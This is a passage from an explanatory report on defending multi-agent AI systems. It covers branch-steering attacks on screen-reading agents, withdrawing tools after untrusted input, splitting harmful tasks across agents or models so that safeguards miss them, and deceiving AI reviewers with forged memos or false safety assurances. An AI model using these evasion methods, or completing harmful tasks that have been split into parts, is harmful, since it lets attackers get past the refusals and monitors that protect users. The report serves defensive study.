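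Planning in advance is much harder for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because the planner has to foresee every screen the agent might meet. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had a planner write a complete plan in advance and a separate model look at the screen. The plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 for tasks in a standard test of agents that use text-based tools. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. It was also vulnerable to an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, in which a fake cookie notice, for example, makes the agent follow the branch that the planner wrote for real ones. Comparing the answers of two different vision models is one defence, but an altered image can make the first model give an answer that looks right to the second.

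A builder can also separate powers over time within one agent. A monitor can permanently withdraw every tool that an injection could call as soon as the agent reads untrusted content. Dongol gave a computer-checked proof that this makes the agent "relatively secure" under certain assumptions, mainly that each injection triggers a single call. This means that an attacker who can tell two possible values of the user's private data apart with an injection could also do so without one.

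The definition permits intended disclosures. If an assistant sends its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an injection that obtains the calendar reveals nothing new, but one that obtains a password reset code does. Removing the agent's email tool only after it reads the attacker's message can be too late, because an injected call may already have sent an email. This is a risk even if the agent has not yet opened the secret file, since its memory may already contain other private data.

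Withdrawing an agent's email tool also stops it from replying to the message it has just read. Relative security does not measure this loss, so a monitor that blocked every action would satisfy it. The theorem covers leaks but not sabotage, though withdrawing the database tool would also stop the agent from carrying out an injected instruction to delete data.

### How dividing a task can hide its purpose

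All these designs protect an agent by keeping information from it. But if the user is the attacker, this may help them, because an agent that sees only a small part of a task may not recognise that the whole task is harmful.

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues studied this in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (April 2026). They gave harmful requests to 13 arrangements of agents in a browser, a coding environment and a desktop computer. All the agents in an arrangement ran on the same model. The arrangements differed in how they divided the work, who could message whom, and how much of the history each agent saw. These are some of the shares of harmful tasks that GPT-4o, an older model, completed:

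| Arrangement | Browser (100 tasks) | Code (160 tasks) | Desktop (44 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator and a single executor | 5% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| Orchestrator and two specialists | 38% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator and four specialists | 31% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Four specialists in a fixed sequence | 16% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Four specialists who message each other freely | 7% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

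The desktop figures rest on very few cases, since 4.5% is two tasks and 15.9% is seven. In the browser, the rise from 10% to 38% is too large to be due to chance. An ordinary performance test would not have revealed this rise, because the team with two specialists also completed slightly more harmless tasks than the single agent (95% versus 93%).

Hagag and colleagues suggest that dividing the work hides its purpose from the agents doing it, as Arora and colleagues suggested about agents told only to click a button. The browser results support this. The orchestrator passed 60 of the 100 browser tasks to its two specialists, which refused only two of them. In the coding tests, where an agent can often tell a program's purpose from its code, the two specialists refused about 42% of the tasks that reached them.

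But most of the change in the browser happened earlier, at the planning stage, where a single agent refused 75% of the requests. The orchestrator refused 94% when it had one executor but only 40% when it had two specialists. It saw the complete request each time, so hidden purpose can't explain the difference. The researchers say that orchestrators divided up tasks without judging whether they were harmful, but this leaves the cause largely unexplained.

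The effect also depended heavily on the model. With two specialists, harmful completion in the browser rose from 9% to 40% for Qwen3-VL and from 27% to 42% for Llama 70B, but only from 1% to 7% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0% to 1% for GPT-5.4. The apparent benefit of a single executor was not consistent across models either. Compared with one agent, it lowered harmful completion for two of the six models, made no difference for one, and raised it for three, including from 9% to 21% for Qwen3-VL.

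Some differences between environments have plausible explanations. When specialists message each other freely in the browser, each one knows the overall goal and can refuse. The coding tests used a fixed sequence of design, coding, review and testing, so a harmful request may have looked like a routine specification by the time it reached the later agents. Yet sharing the full history among agents made GPT-4o safer in only one of six comparisons. Hagag and colleagues say they lack a coherent theory of these results and recommend testing each system in its own setting. They tested only attacks by malicious users, not prompt injection, and none of their systems had a dedicated monitor.

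*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that an attacker can divide a task among different models, each safe alone, without relying on the victim's system to divide it. A capable model with good safeguards does the difficult parts that look innocent, and a weaker model with poor safeguards does the easy parts that are plainly harmful. The models don't have to be different, since in the later browser results, copies of GPT-4o together completed tasks that one copy usually refused. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite work from 2025 on coordinated attacks whose parts look innocuous individually, and warn that a record of all the messages may not be enough to detect such coordination. Diversity lets the attacker choose a suitable model for each part of the task, and each model's developer sees only the part its own model does.

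### Reviewers who have not heard the arguments

Withholding information can also make reviewers more independent. In *Refute-or-Promote*, Agarwal (2026) used this approach in a 31-day search for flaws in security libraries, compilers and other software. Some agents proposed flaws and argued for them, while others, the critics, were told to disprove them. In the first round, the critics received the claim but not the argument for it. In the next round, one critic read a full summary of the discussion, another read only the claim, and a stronger model read selected parts.

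The process rejected about 79% of some 171 proposed flaws. At least one rejection was wrong, and the rate does not show whether the others were right. The critics unanimously dismissed a real flaw because triggering it seemed to require a 174-megabyte file, but an agent with a different assignment later found a way to trigger it with 4.8 kilobytes. Agarwal also withheld the arguments in every run, so the effect of withholding them is unknown. Song's experiments, which Agarwal cites, provide better evidence. In them, reviewers with a fresh context did better than reviewers who continued in the session that had produced the work.

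Fresh reviewers cannot replace evidence. In an early part of the search, more than 80 agents, including ten dedicated reviewers, wrongly agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a serious flaw. A fresh agent refuted the claim by compiling the software and running three tests, which it may have been more willing to do because it started fresh.

The database company could show its second reviewer the proposed deletion and the company's records, but not the ticket's explanation. The reviewer would then not see the kind of plausible specialist explanation that deceived strong reviewers in the attacks by Liu and colleagues. A forged memo among the records could still deceive the reviewer.

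### Alarms and assurances

Reviewers also check some claims less carefully than others, often in a way that helps an attacker. Liu and Gao, whose models were misled by false claims that code contained a safety check, measured how often the models questioned such claims. DeepSeek-chat disputed a false alarm in 80% of its answers but a false assurance in only 28%. When a separate call asked it to check each claim against the code, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. The model could therefore recognise both, but apparently stopped checking when it was given an assurance.

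To compare models, Liu and Gao measured how far each kind of false note moved the verdicts towards its own claim, relative to true notes about the same code:

asymmetry = [P(safe, false assurance) − P(safe, true note)] − [P(vulnerable, false alarm) − P(vulnerable, true note)]

The result is positive if assurances are more persuasive than alarms. It averaged 0.16 across seven models not used to develop the measure, and was positive for six of them. The exception, Kimi K2.6, called most functions vulnerable whatever the notes claimed. Another model, Qwen-plus, seemed unaffected by false assurances at first, but in a later test they lowered the share of flaws it found by 11 percentage points. A company therefore can't assume that a model that seems unaffected lacks this weakness.

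A builder can reverse the inequality by sending every reassuring claim to a separate check and letting objections stand until someone reviews them. A false reassurance may lose the company a table, which is worse than the delay caused by a false objection. The auditor should see the result of each check. In development tests, telling the auditor that the code contradicted a claim raised accuracy by 13 points, about twice as much as silently removing the claim.

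### When each inequality protects

| Inequality | It protects if | It fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Only one agent has dangerous tools | No untrusted text reaches that agent, and software checks the origin of the values it uses | The attacker is the user, or can write to a source that the rules trust |
| An agent loses its tools during a task | It loses them no later than its first untrusted read and never regains them | The task needs those tools afterwards |
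| Executors see only part of a task | An agent that sees the whole request judges it and can stop it | The orchestrator hands out the parts without judging the whole |
| A reviewer has not seen the arguments | It can examine the original evidence or run a test | Somebody has forged the evidence |
| Reassurances get more scrutiny than alarms | A separate step checks them against a source the attacker can't alter | The check relies on the attacker's own documents |

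Some of these conditions conflict. An orchestrator that never reads tickets is safe from text hidden in them, but it can't judge whether a request makes sense. The company can resolve this by having a reviewer without tools read the ticket and return only an approval or a refusal. If a deletion also requires an exact entry in the approvals log, an attacker who hijacks the reviewer can block legitimate changes but can't delete anything.
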